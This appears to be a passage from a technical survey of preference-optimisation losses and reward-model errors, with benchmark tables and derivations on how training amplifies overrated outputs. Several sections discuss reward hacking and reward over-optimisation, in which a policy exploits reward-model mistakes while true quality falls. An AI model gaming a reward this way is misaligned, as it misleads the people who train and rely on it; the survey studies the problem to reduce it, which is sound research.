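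Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) replaces GRPO's linear surrogate with a logistic one. A wrong answer's weight then depends on its score and is highest when the answer is more probable per token than the correct ones. The resulting loss resembles the all-pairs loss, but uses average log-probabilities instead of implicit rewards. CAPO therefore brings GRPO closer to ordinary AUC optimisation rather than to a top-weighted objective.

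CAPO also excludes correct answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses. It excludes wrong answers to which the reference model assigns very high probability, because their reasoning may be nearly right. Wang and colleagues found that training became unstable without this filter. But the filter excludes some of the most confident wrong answers, which a top-weighted objective would penalise most.

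CAPO still improved the ranking considerably. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUC of 0.78 after CAPO and 0.63 after GRPO. For the 7B version, the figures were 0.79 and 0.54. Accuracy was similar under both methods. Wang and colleagues also used the 7B model's confidence to choose among several answers to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which gave an accuracy of 38.3% after CAPO and 33.3% after GRPO.

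### Which loss works best in practice?

Leng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of set-level losses. For three of the four models, they collected answers from 16 other models and used a reward model to choose the good and bad sets. The fourth, Qwen3 4B, wrote its own answers to maths problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The table gives average scores on benchmarks, which cover maths, reasoning, coding and following instructions in the first three columns and only maths in the last.

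| Loss | Gemma 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 | 45.7 |
| DPO, best and worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 | not reported |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 46.6 |
| Group means | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 47.3 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 | 47.6 |

Using more outputs helped the two OLMo models and Qwen, but not Gemma. Much of the advantage disappeared when DPO used the highest- and lowest-rated outputs instead of a random pair. The set-level losses performed similarly, and none was best throughout, even though they give very different weights to a top-scored bad output.

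An extra training term that directly raises the probability of good outputs mattered far more. All the results in the table include it. Removing it lowered Gemma's average score at the end of training from 29.7 to 8.6 with the group-means loss. All four set-level losses depend only on gaps between scores, so they can fall even when good outputs become less likely, as long as the likelihood of bad outputs falls further.

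Liu and colleagues found larger differences. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight outputs per prompt and measured accuracy on two maths benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500) and one programming benchmark (APPS). The GraphDPO results here are from training without its option of adding a known correct solution.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
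| DPO, best and worst | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| MPO | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

The advantage of comparing every good output with the top-scored bad ones may depend on other details of training. GraphDPO's lead over MPO on the maths benchmarks seems to support this kind of comparison. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so GraphDPO has only two layers there and is the same as the softmax loss. But in the experiments by Leng and colleagues, the softmax loss beat MPO on Gemma and lost to it on the other three models. On APPS, GraphDPO sorts programs by the share of tests they pass, which often allows more than two layers, and its lead over the next-best method was largest there.

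The evidence for *DGPO* is weaker. The method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on five benchmarks from 22.0% to 24.7%, ahead of three variants of DPO. But 2.0 of those 2.7 points came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 0% to 10%, or three problems out of 30. Its "bad" outputs were also unusual. They were solutions to a reversed version of the problem, in which the original answer becomes part of the question, and they counted as bad even if they were correct.

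None of these studies measured how harmful the worst outputs were or how often the policy produced them. Most reported average accuracy. The original MPO paper reported a win rate up to 17.5% higher than the best earlier method's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. LiPO's dialogue tests used the part of their dataset about helpfulness but not the part about harm.

The AUC results for CAPO come closest because they at least show how a model ranks its wrong answers. But an average AUC of 0.79 doesn't measure how often the top-scored answer to a question is wrong, and a maths benchmark scores a small slip and a nonsensical answer the same.

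## Which reward-model mistakes damage the trained policy

A reward model can rank almost every pair of outputs correctly and still lead to a bad policy. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards the outputs with the highest ratings, so one overrated output at the top can do more damage than many misordered outputs further down.

### How training magnifies high ratings

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to one. To see why, write out the objective for a single prompt:

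$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward and the penalty combine into one logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Dividing the denominators by their sum over all possible outputs, *Z*, gives a probability distribution, π\*, and turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls the weighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ "exponential tilting" and argues that it can amplify errors in a learned reward.

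If the reference model's outputs have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the top tenth of outputs by rating makes up 63% of the trained policy's outputs, and the bottom half makes up 0.7%.

Overrating an output by 0.2 multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever its correct rating. But the effect on the policy depends heavily on that rating. When a group makes up 1% of the reference model's outputs and its correct rating is about 0.1, this error raises its share of the policy's outputs from 0.001% to 0.009%. If the correct rating is about 0.8, the share rises from 1.4% to 9.2%.

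### Errors at the top and at the bottom

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this observation into a theorem. They measure an output's true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the reference model's outputs are spread evenly along it. An output with a quality of 0.8 is then better than 80% of what the reference model writes. They also assume that the reward model hands out the same ratings as a perfect one would, but to the wrong outputs. If *q(u)* is the true quality of the outputs rated *u*, the trained policy's win rate against the reference model is

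$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

This is an average of true quality in which the weight grows exponentially with the rating. The KL divergence depends only on beta, so every such reward model moves the policy equally far from the reference model. The reward models differ in how much that move improves true quality.

Zhang and colleagues compare reward models that reverse the order of the best c% of outputs ("top c% wrong") with reward models that reverse the order of the worst c% ("worst c% wrong"). The table applies their formula to two cases, reversing the best half and reversing the worst half. Each reversal misorders a quarter of all pairs.

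| Beta | Win rate, correct ratings | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 51% | 99% |

When the top half is reversed, the win rate first rises and then falls as beta gets smaller. This is the usual pattern of reward over-optimisation, in which ratings keep rising while quality declines. When the bottom half is reversed, the policy ends up almost as good as it would with correct ratings.

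The paper's curves also show that a policy can win most comparisons even if its reward model misranks most outputs, as long as the model ranks the best ones correctly. If the model ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the order of the rest, the same formula gives a win rate of 64% at a beta of 0.1, 84% at 0.05 and 97% at 0.02. With correct ratings throughout, the win rates would be 90%, 95% and 98%.

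The theorem needs careful reading because "the top" can mean the outputs that are truly best or the outputs with the highest ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as error in the high-reward region, but their "top c% wrong" curves shuffle only outputs that are truly good. At a beta of 0.1, reversing the order of the best 10% lowers the win rate only from 90% to 89%, because each of those outputs is still better than nine tenths of the alternatives. The curves leave out terrible outputs with high ratings, which count just as heavily as excellent outputs with the same ratings because the weight in the formula depends on the rating.

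The formula also assumes that equally good outputs always get the same rating and that training reaches the exact optimum, neither of which is true in practice.

### Two reward models with the same error rate

Consider two reward models that each misorder about 2% of all pairs, with quality spread evenly as before.

The first reward model reverses the order of the worst 14% of outputs and ranks everything else correctly. It misorders only pairs in which both outputs come from that 14%, which make up 0.14², or 1.96%, of all pairs. The second moves the worst 1% of outputs to the top and leaves the rest in order. It misorders every pair with one output from that 1% and one from the other 99%, which make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, of all pairs.

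With beta at 0.1, the truly worst 1% of outputs make up about 0.002% of what the first policy writes and about 9.5% of what the second writes. With correct ratings, they would make up 0.0005%.

| Beta | Worst 1%, under the first model | Worst 1%, under the second | Win rate, first | Win rate, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 58% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 9.5% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0% | 63% | 99% | 37% |

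At a beta of 1, a developer comparing win rates would see no difference between the two policies. At a beta of 0.1, the second policy still beats the reference model 81% of the time, even though nearly one in ten of its answers comes from the worst 1%.

AUC depends on where the developer draws the line between good and bad. If the bottom half counts as bad, the first reward model has an AUC of 1 and the second has 0.98, which most developers would consider excellent. If only the worst 1% counts as bad, the first has 0.87 and the second has 0. AUC would then reveal the second model's flaw, but only because someone had already identified and labeled the dangerous outputs. A strong *p*-norm push would separate the two models sharply even with the line at the median, because each output the second model overrates outranks every good one.

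### Rubrics that tell excellent answers apart

Zhang and colleagues tested whether accuracy among the top outputs helps in practice. They used rubrics instead of an ordinary reward model. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for a prompt, such as whether an answer names the correct diagnosis. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

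GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone. For the refined versions, it also saw two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The answers came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The most elaborate version repeated this step with great answers from several models, comparing the two highest-scoring ones each time. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics with GRPO. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

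| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. The diverse rubrics delayed this decline. Scores on HealthBench, which uses expert-written rubrics, were also higher with the diverse rubrics (0.351) than with the initial ones (0.300), so the gain didn't come only from matching GPT-4.1's preferences.

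To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, counting ties as errors. One great pair raised agreement on high-quality answers from 40.3% to 45.8% but barely changed it on low-quality ones (66.2% to 66.7%), as the theorem would suggest. The last step, adding diversity, fits the theorem less well, because it lowered agreement on high-quality answers from 49.2% to 47.9% and the policy still improved.

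These experiments are about telling excellent answers from very good ones, and a rubric could do that well but still overrate a dangerous answer. The health rubrics show a small hint of a trade-off. Good pairs accounted for 56.5% of the refinements that added penalties or prohibitions, and great pairs for 43.5%, but great pairs accounted for slightly more of the refinements about risk and safety.

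### Mistakes that do no harm, and some that help

The exponential formula describes where training would finish. Developers usually stop much sooner, so it also matters which outputs gain probability along the way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for a simplified policy with a single prompt and no penalty. When the model represents each output independently, the output's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) changes at the rate

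$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An output needs an above-average rating to gain, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Many errors are therefore **benign**. If a reward model rates a bad output −0.5 instead of −0.9, and the policy's average rating is 0, training makes the output less likely either way. An exception can occur when the policy represents a bad output much like a highly rated one, because making one more likely then makes the other more likely.

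An error is **harmful** if it rates a bad output above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Shang and colleagues also point out that a bad output with a middling rating can slow training if it is common and its rating is above average. This qualifies the lesson from the exponential formula, since a mistake well below the top of the ranking can still do damage in a training run of ordinary length.

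The most surprising category is the **beneficial** error, which speeds up training. Suppose that the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The best output is further above average, but the mediocre one is a hundred times as common, so its logit grows about 89 times as fast. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, and progress towards the best one nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly rates the mediocre output −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

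They saw something similar in Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both. In some cases, though, half credit worked when all-or-nothing credit failed.

### An accuracy measure that ignores harmless errors

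Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the preferred output scores above every rejected one. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version. It counts an example as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's own outputs to the prompt. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred output 2 and the rejected one 3. Ordinary accuracy always counts this as an error. The harm-aware version counts it only if the policy's average is 3 or lower, because otherwise training would push the rejected output down anyway.

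The measure therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model's errors could be serious for a weak policy but harmless for a stronger one whose average is higher.

To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and it led to better choices of reward model. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to examples with probable outputs didn't help consistently.

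Even the better measure is a weak guide. Shang and colleagues suggest this is because rankings carry only coarse information about the true reward and because test sets often lack the prompts and outputs that matter. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set, was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

### Why accuracy alone doesn't predict success

Accuracy depends only on the order of the ratings, but training also depends on the gaps between them. At a beta of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the higher-rated output's probability relative to the other's by 148, while a gap of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.1. If the order is correct, both gaps count equally toward accuracy.

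In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how training speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely the ratings vary across the outputs the policy actually writes. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and each training step achieves little. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. For example, if a policy writes two outputs equally often, ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 give a variance of 0.16, and ratings of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.0001. The lower bound on training time is then about twelve times higher for the second pair.

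A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make training arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate one can make it fast by rating a single good output much higher than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model that clearly separates one policy's usual outputs may give nearly equal ratings to another's.

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models whose ratings they had put on the same scale. They trained five of these reward models on different mixtures of outputs from the policy and from other models. A sixth ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them ratings that were closer together. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

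| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but had low reward variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

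The negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general, because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that improved the policy slowly. They also found that accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward while moving less from the reference model. For best-of-N sampling, the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

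### What a small AUC gap guarantees

Pairwise objectives can still be a good choice. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that, under certain conditions, a policy with a nearly optimal AUC must be close to the best policy on average. The result assumes only that the chance of one output beating another rises with the difference in reward. The exact relationship can be unknown and doesn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

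The AUC in this theorem is computed over pairs of comparisons. Each comparison has a first and a second output, and its score is the second output's implicit reward minus the first's. Suppose comparison A scores 3 and comparison B scores 1, and a labeller preferred the second output in A but the first output in B. The two comparisons are in the right order because A scores higher. Ordinary ranking accuracy would count B as wrong because it uses only the sign of each score, while Kallus's version also uses the size.

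The proof has two steps. If the AUC gap (the best possible AUC minus the policy's) is small enough, it is at least some constant times the mean squared error in these leads, after rescaling. The error in the leads then limits the error in the policy. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi^*(y\mid x)\big|\ \le\ C\sqrt{\text{AUC gap}}$$

where π is the trained policy, adjusted to a fixed distance from the reference model, and π\* is the best policy at that distance. Making the AUC gap a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller.

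This supports using AUC, because a developer who can't say which comparisons matter most can treat them all equally and still approach the right policy. But the left-hand side of the inequality weights each error by how often the reference model produces that output. If training wrongly raises an output's probability by 0.1, and the reference model produces it once in a million samples, the error adds only 0.0000001 to the total.

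The theorem also assumes that every output the reference model can produce has a probability of at least some fixed ε. For long answers, ε is tiny. For example, a 100-token answer in which each token had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Dividing the bound by ε limits the error on any single output, but that limit would be far too large to be useful.

The theorem also requires that the differences in implicit reward be bounded, that the comparisons cover what the reference model writes, and that the model be able to represent the best policy. Kallus notes that if the model can't represent the best policy, the policy that best fits the preferences may not be close to it. The theorem bounds the error in the leads by a multiple of the square root of the gap in exact AUC. With a logistic surrogate, the general bound is weaker and uses the fourth root of the excess loss. If the surrogate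 loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum, for example, the error is only guaranteed to be within some multiple of 0.1.

In a small test with Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts, the pairs-of-pairs method with a logistic loss did about as well as DPO when preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, and better when they didn't. Kallus describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

### The argument for win rate

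Zhang and Ranganath's argument for win rate also supports scoring a policy by an average. It assumes only the preference data and two conditions that any score must meet. First, if the policy and its competitor each always write one fixed answer, the policy's score must rise with the chance that a judge prefers its answer. Second, the score of a mixture of two policies must be the same mixture of their scores. Only win rate and its rescaled versions meet both conditions.

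Zhang and Ranganath show that a DPO model's win rate can fall while its loss falls, even if the policy keeps generating fresh outputs for comparison. They therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than loss.

The mixture condition is reasonable for judging typical quality, but it limits how much weight rare disasters can get. If 0.1% of a policy's answers are disastrous, replacing them with perfect ones can raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

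Rescaling can help somewhat. If the developer averages the logarithm of the preference probability, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance of winning is penalized twice as heavily as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance (−13.8 against −6.9). But this only accounts for harm that affects the preference probabilities, and judges may reject a careless answer as often as a dangerous one. The theorem shows what preference data alone can support, and a developer who cares about severity needs to measure it separately.

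Optimising win rate directly also proved difficult. In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Ranganath found that how far training reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of beta or preference model did. Even replacing the learned preference model with the judge used for evaluation didn't reliably help.

### Rare outputs with very high ratings

The average guarantees are weakest for a rare bad output that the reward model greatly overrates. In the earlier example, ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1. If the reference model also writes a particular bad output once in a million samples, that output appears in only about two of every million pairs, so the reward model's ranking accuracy is at least 99.9998% however high it rates the output. A preference dataset of 100,000 sampled outputs would have about a 10% chance of including it.

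| Rating of the rare bad output | Its probability under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 2.0 | 18% |

The AUC gap hardly changes between these rows because AUC doesn't measure how far ahead the top-ranked output is. Kallus's theorem allows for this through its bound on the implicit rewards and its constant, which can be very large. Zhang and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by assuming that no rating exceeds 1.

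Whether real reward models make such errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if reward errors are light-tailed, so that large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the KL penalty can make the policy as good as desired. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the model they started from. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

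Reinforcement learning only reinforces outputs that the policy samples, and Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have little effect over a limited training run. A policy that never samples the overrated output during training won't learn to prefer it, so the 18% is what complete optimisation would produce and may not match the result of an ordinary run.

The protection is weaker if the overrated output is one of many similar outputs. For example, a reward model might overrate any answer that cites an impressive but invented source, and training on the common answers of this kind could make the rare ones more likely too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that optimisation changes which outputs the policy writes. A reward model that is accurate on the original preference data may therefore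 be inaccurate on the new outputs.

Capping the ratings limits the damage even if nobody knows which outputs the reward model overrates. In the example, a cap of 1 would hold the rare output to one in 100,000, or ten times its original frequency, however badly the reward model misjudged it. The cap doesn't correct the ranking, since the bad output still ties for the top rating. It also wouldn't have helped with the reward model that moved the worst 1% to the top, because that model rated no output above 1.

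## How bad outputs survive good separation

A policy can rank nearly every good output in its training data above every bad one and still write bad outputs. Reward-model errors are one cause, but this can also happen when every label and rating is correct. The table lists five conditions under which it happens. A top-weighted objective helps with few of these conditions, because it only changes how much weight training gives to high-scoring bad outputs in the data.

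| Condition | Would a top-weighted objective help? |
|---|---|
| Training improved the reference model's order, but the policy still prefers the bad output | Only if the score is log-probability, not implicit reward |
| Nobody sampled the bad output | No |
| The policy writes the bad output too rarely for its reward to matter | No |
| Probability moved to outputs outside the data | Not until those outputs enter the data |
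| Two-way labels or averages hide a severe failure | Only if the severe output also scores high |

### Correct by implicit reward, wrong by probability

DPO trains the implicit reward, but users receive outputs according to their probability. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain bad output as a good one, and training cuts this to 100 times. The good output's implicit reward is now higher than the bad one's by β log 10 (0.23 when β = 0.1), so the pair counts as correctly ordered. But when the policy writes one of the two, it still writes the bad one 99% of the time.

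*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that accuracy on implicit rewards measures the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred output relative to that of the other, with half credit if the ratio hasn't changed. An untrained copy of the reference model therefore scores exactly 50%, however well it ranks the outputs.

Chen and colleagues, in their 2024 study of preference rankings, derived how far perfect training would move a pair. If a share α of raters prefers the good output, the best policy satisfies

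$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1 and 60% of raters in agreement, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The bad output that was 1,000 times as likely as the good one would still be about 17 times as likely. For the two to become equally likely, about two thirds of raters would have to prefer the good output at a beta of 0.1, and 97% at a beta of 0.5. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which looks like 100% agreement. The loss then sets no limit on the ratio, so the result depends on when training stops.

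The models that Chen and colleagues tested were far from this ideal. Zephyr 7B DPO gave the preferred output the higher probability in 42% of pairs from one dataset, while perfect training would have reached between 90% and 100%, depending on beta. Adjusting for length raised the 42% to 54%. The researchers also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly, and had mostly widened the gaps in pairs that were already correct.

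Their explanation is that a pair's order changes only when its loss is very low. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the bad output than for the good one by *c*, the order changes when the loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At a beta of 0.1, that threshold is 0.41 when the bad output is 1,000 times as likely (*c* = 6.9), but only 0.009 when *c* = 47. At a loss that low, the logistic weight on the pair is also 0.009, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

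A reference model often gives two long answers very different log-probabilities. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of 47. They estimated that even the ideal policy at a beta of 0.1 would give the rejected output the higher probability in 45.5% of pairs.

That estimate depends on the scale of the rewards. The average reward gap divided by beta was 0.20, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that 50.5% of raters preferred the better answer. Real agreement was probably higher, but even 60% agreement would shift the log-probability gap by 4, which is small compared with 47, so the conclusion probably holds.

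Newer measurements are mixed. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports that DPO versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B ranked 65% to 82% of pairs correctly on data like their training data. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices subtle differences in quality, their average accuracy was 53% to 56%. When the worse answer had the better style, it was 13% to 19%, far below chance. By contrast, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that every method it tested for training on ranked outputs brought the model's own ranking closer to the target.

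Some recent training settings allow much larger shifts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, divides each output's log-probability ratio by the output's length and sets beta to 5. This is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.1 for two 50-token answers and 0.01 for two 500-token answers. With 60% agreement, the longer answers could then shift by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷, compared with 58 for the shorter ones.

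Users may rarely see the bad output in a stored pair even if the policy gives it a higher probability than the good one. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the policy may almost never write either answer word for word. The wrong order matters most when the bad output is short or represents a kind of answer that the policy often gives.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the margin that DPO aims for. As beta grows, the DPO loss divided by beta approaches

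$$\max\big(0,\ \delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta_\pi\big)$$

where δ is the log-probability of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one, under the reference model or the policy. This is a hinge loss whose target is the reference model's own gap. If that gap is −6.9, a policy with a gap of −4.6 has already met the target.

Constrained Preference Optimization, an alternative to DPO, adds a positive margin. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. Deliberately spoiling the reference model by training it on rejected answers made the gap much larger, at 27.6% against 17.2%.

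Giving more weight to misordered pairs doesn't always help. AMaPO does this and beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. But *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave those pairs less weight, concentrated on pairs the model already ranked correctly, and also beat DPO.

For the 100-to-1 pair, the choice of score matters more than the choice of weights. A top-weighted objective based on implicit rewards wouldn't correct the pair, because implicit rewards already rank the good output above the bad one. The same objective based on log-probabilities would rank the bad output higher and push it down strongly.

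### Bad outputs that nobody sampled

If an output has a probability of one in 10,000, sixteen samples will not include it 99.8% of the time. The output is then in neither the good set nor the bad set, so the policy can separate the two sets perfectly without affecting that output.

| Probability of the bad output | Chance that 16 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
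| 1 in 100 | 85% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | 3 million |

These figures are for a single prompt. If the same kind of fault has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample on every prompt, then sixteen samples for each of 100,000 prompts would include it about 160 times. Training on those examples might well reduce it on all prompts. But if a fault is specific to one prompt, such as a wrong dose for a particular drug, samples from the other 99,999 prompts don't help reduce it.

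A bad output can be sampled and still be left out of training, because a pipeline that keeps only the best and worst of sixteen outputs will discard one that the judge places in the middle.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO can't promote good behaviour that the data don't cover, however low the loss.

Preference training can change the probability of outputs that are not in the data, because a language model represents similar texts in similar ways. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on a pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. This can help if learning to refuse one dangerous request makes the policy refuse related ones. But it can also make an unseen bad answer more likely if that answer resembles a good one in everything except the detail that makes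 it dangerous.

A top-weighted objective can't correct a bad output that is missing from the data, because that output has no height and adds nothing to the loss, whatever the value of *p*. At most, the objective can push down harder on a similar bad output that is in the data and scores high.

### Correct rewards on improbable outputs

Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own outputs, so it can in principle correct anything the policy produces. But in the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the correction to each output is proportional to how often the policy produces it. Suppose a bad output has a reward of −1 and the average reward is 0.8. At a probability of 10%, the output's logit falls at a rate of 0.1 × 1.8, or 0.18. At a probability of one in a million, the rate is 0.0000018, so the same correction takes roughly 100,000 times as long.

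Shang and colleagues also prove a general result. Take two reward functions that differ only on a set of outputs to which the policy initially gives a total probability of *q*. Training on either one for a time *T* produces policies that differ by at most ε, provided that

$$q\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here ε limits the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest disagreement between the reward functions, and *B* is the length of the longest vector the policy uses to represent an output.

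Suppose one reward function gives the rare outputs the worst possible reward, −1, and another gives them the best, +1, so that Δ is 2. If *B* and *T* are both 1 and *q* is below about one in 2.2 million, the policies differ by at most one percentage point.

Shang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because wrong rewards on rare outputs do little damage. But correct rewards on those outputs also have little effect. If a policy writes a disastrous answer once in ten million tries, it may be about as likely to write it after training, even if the reward model scores that answer correctly.

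The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. Doubling *T* to 2 lowers the limit on *q* to about one in 50 billion. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple linear policy. In real training, most runs never sample the rare output, and the few that do push its probability down at full strength. Changes to similar outputs could also raise or lower that probability.

In DPO, the weight on a rejected output depends on the difference in implicit reward between the two outputs in its pair. That difference starts at zero for every pair, so a rare output gets the same initial weight, 0.5, as a common one. Developers who can write or find examples of a rare danger can therefore train against it directly by using them as the rejected outputs in DPO pairs.

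A top-weighted objective could make the reward model's rating more accurate for a rare output that it had ranked too high. Under this theorem, however, if the output is improbable enough, the more accurate rating hardly changes the policy in a limited training run.

### Probability that moves outside the pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so dividing both outputs' probabilities by 100 leaves it unchanged. Suppose one policy assigns a probability of 50% to the good output and 10% to the bad one, and another assigns them 0.5% and 0.1%. Both policies have the same loss on the pair, but all other outputs together have a probability of 40% under the first policy and 99.4% under the second.

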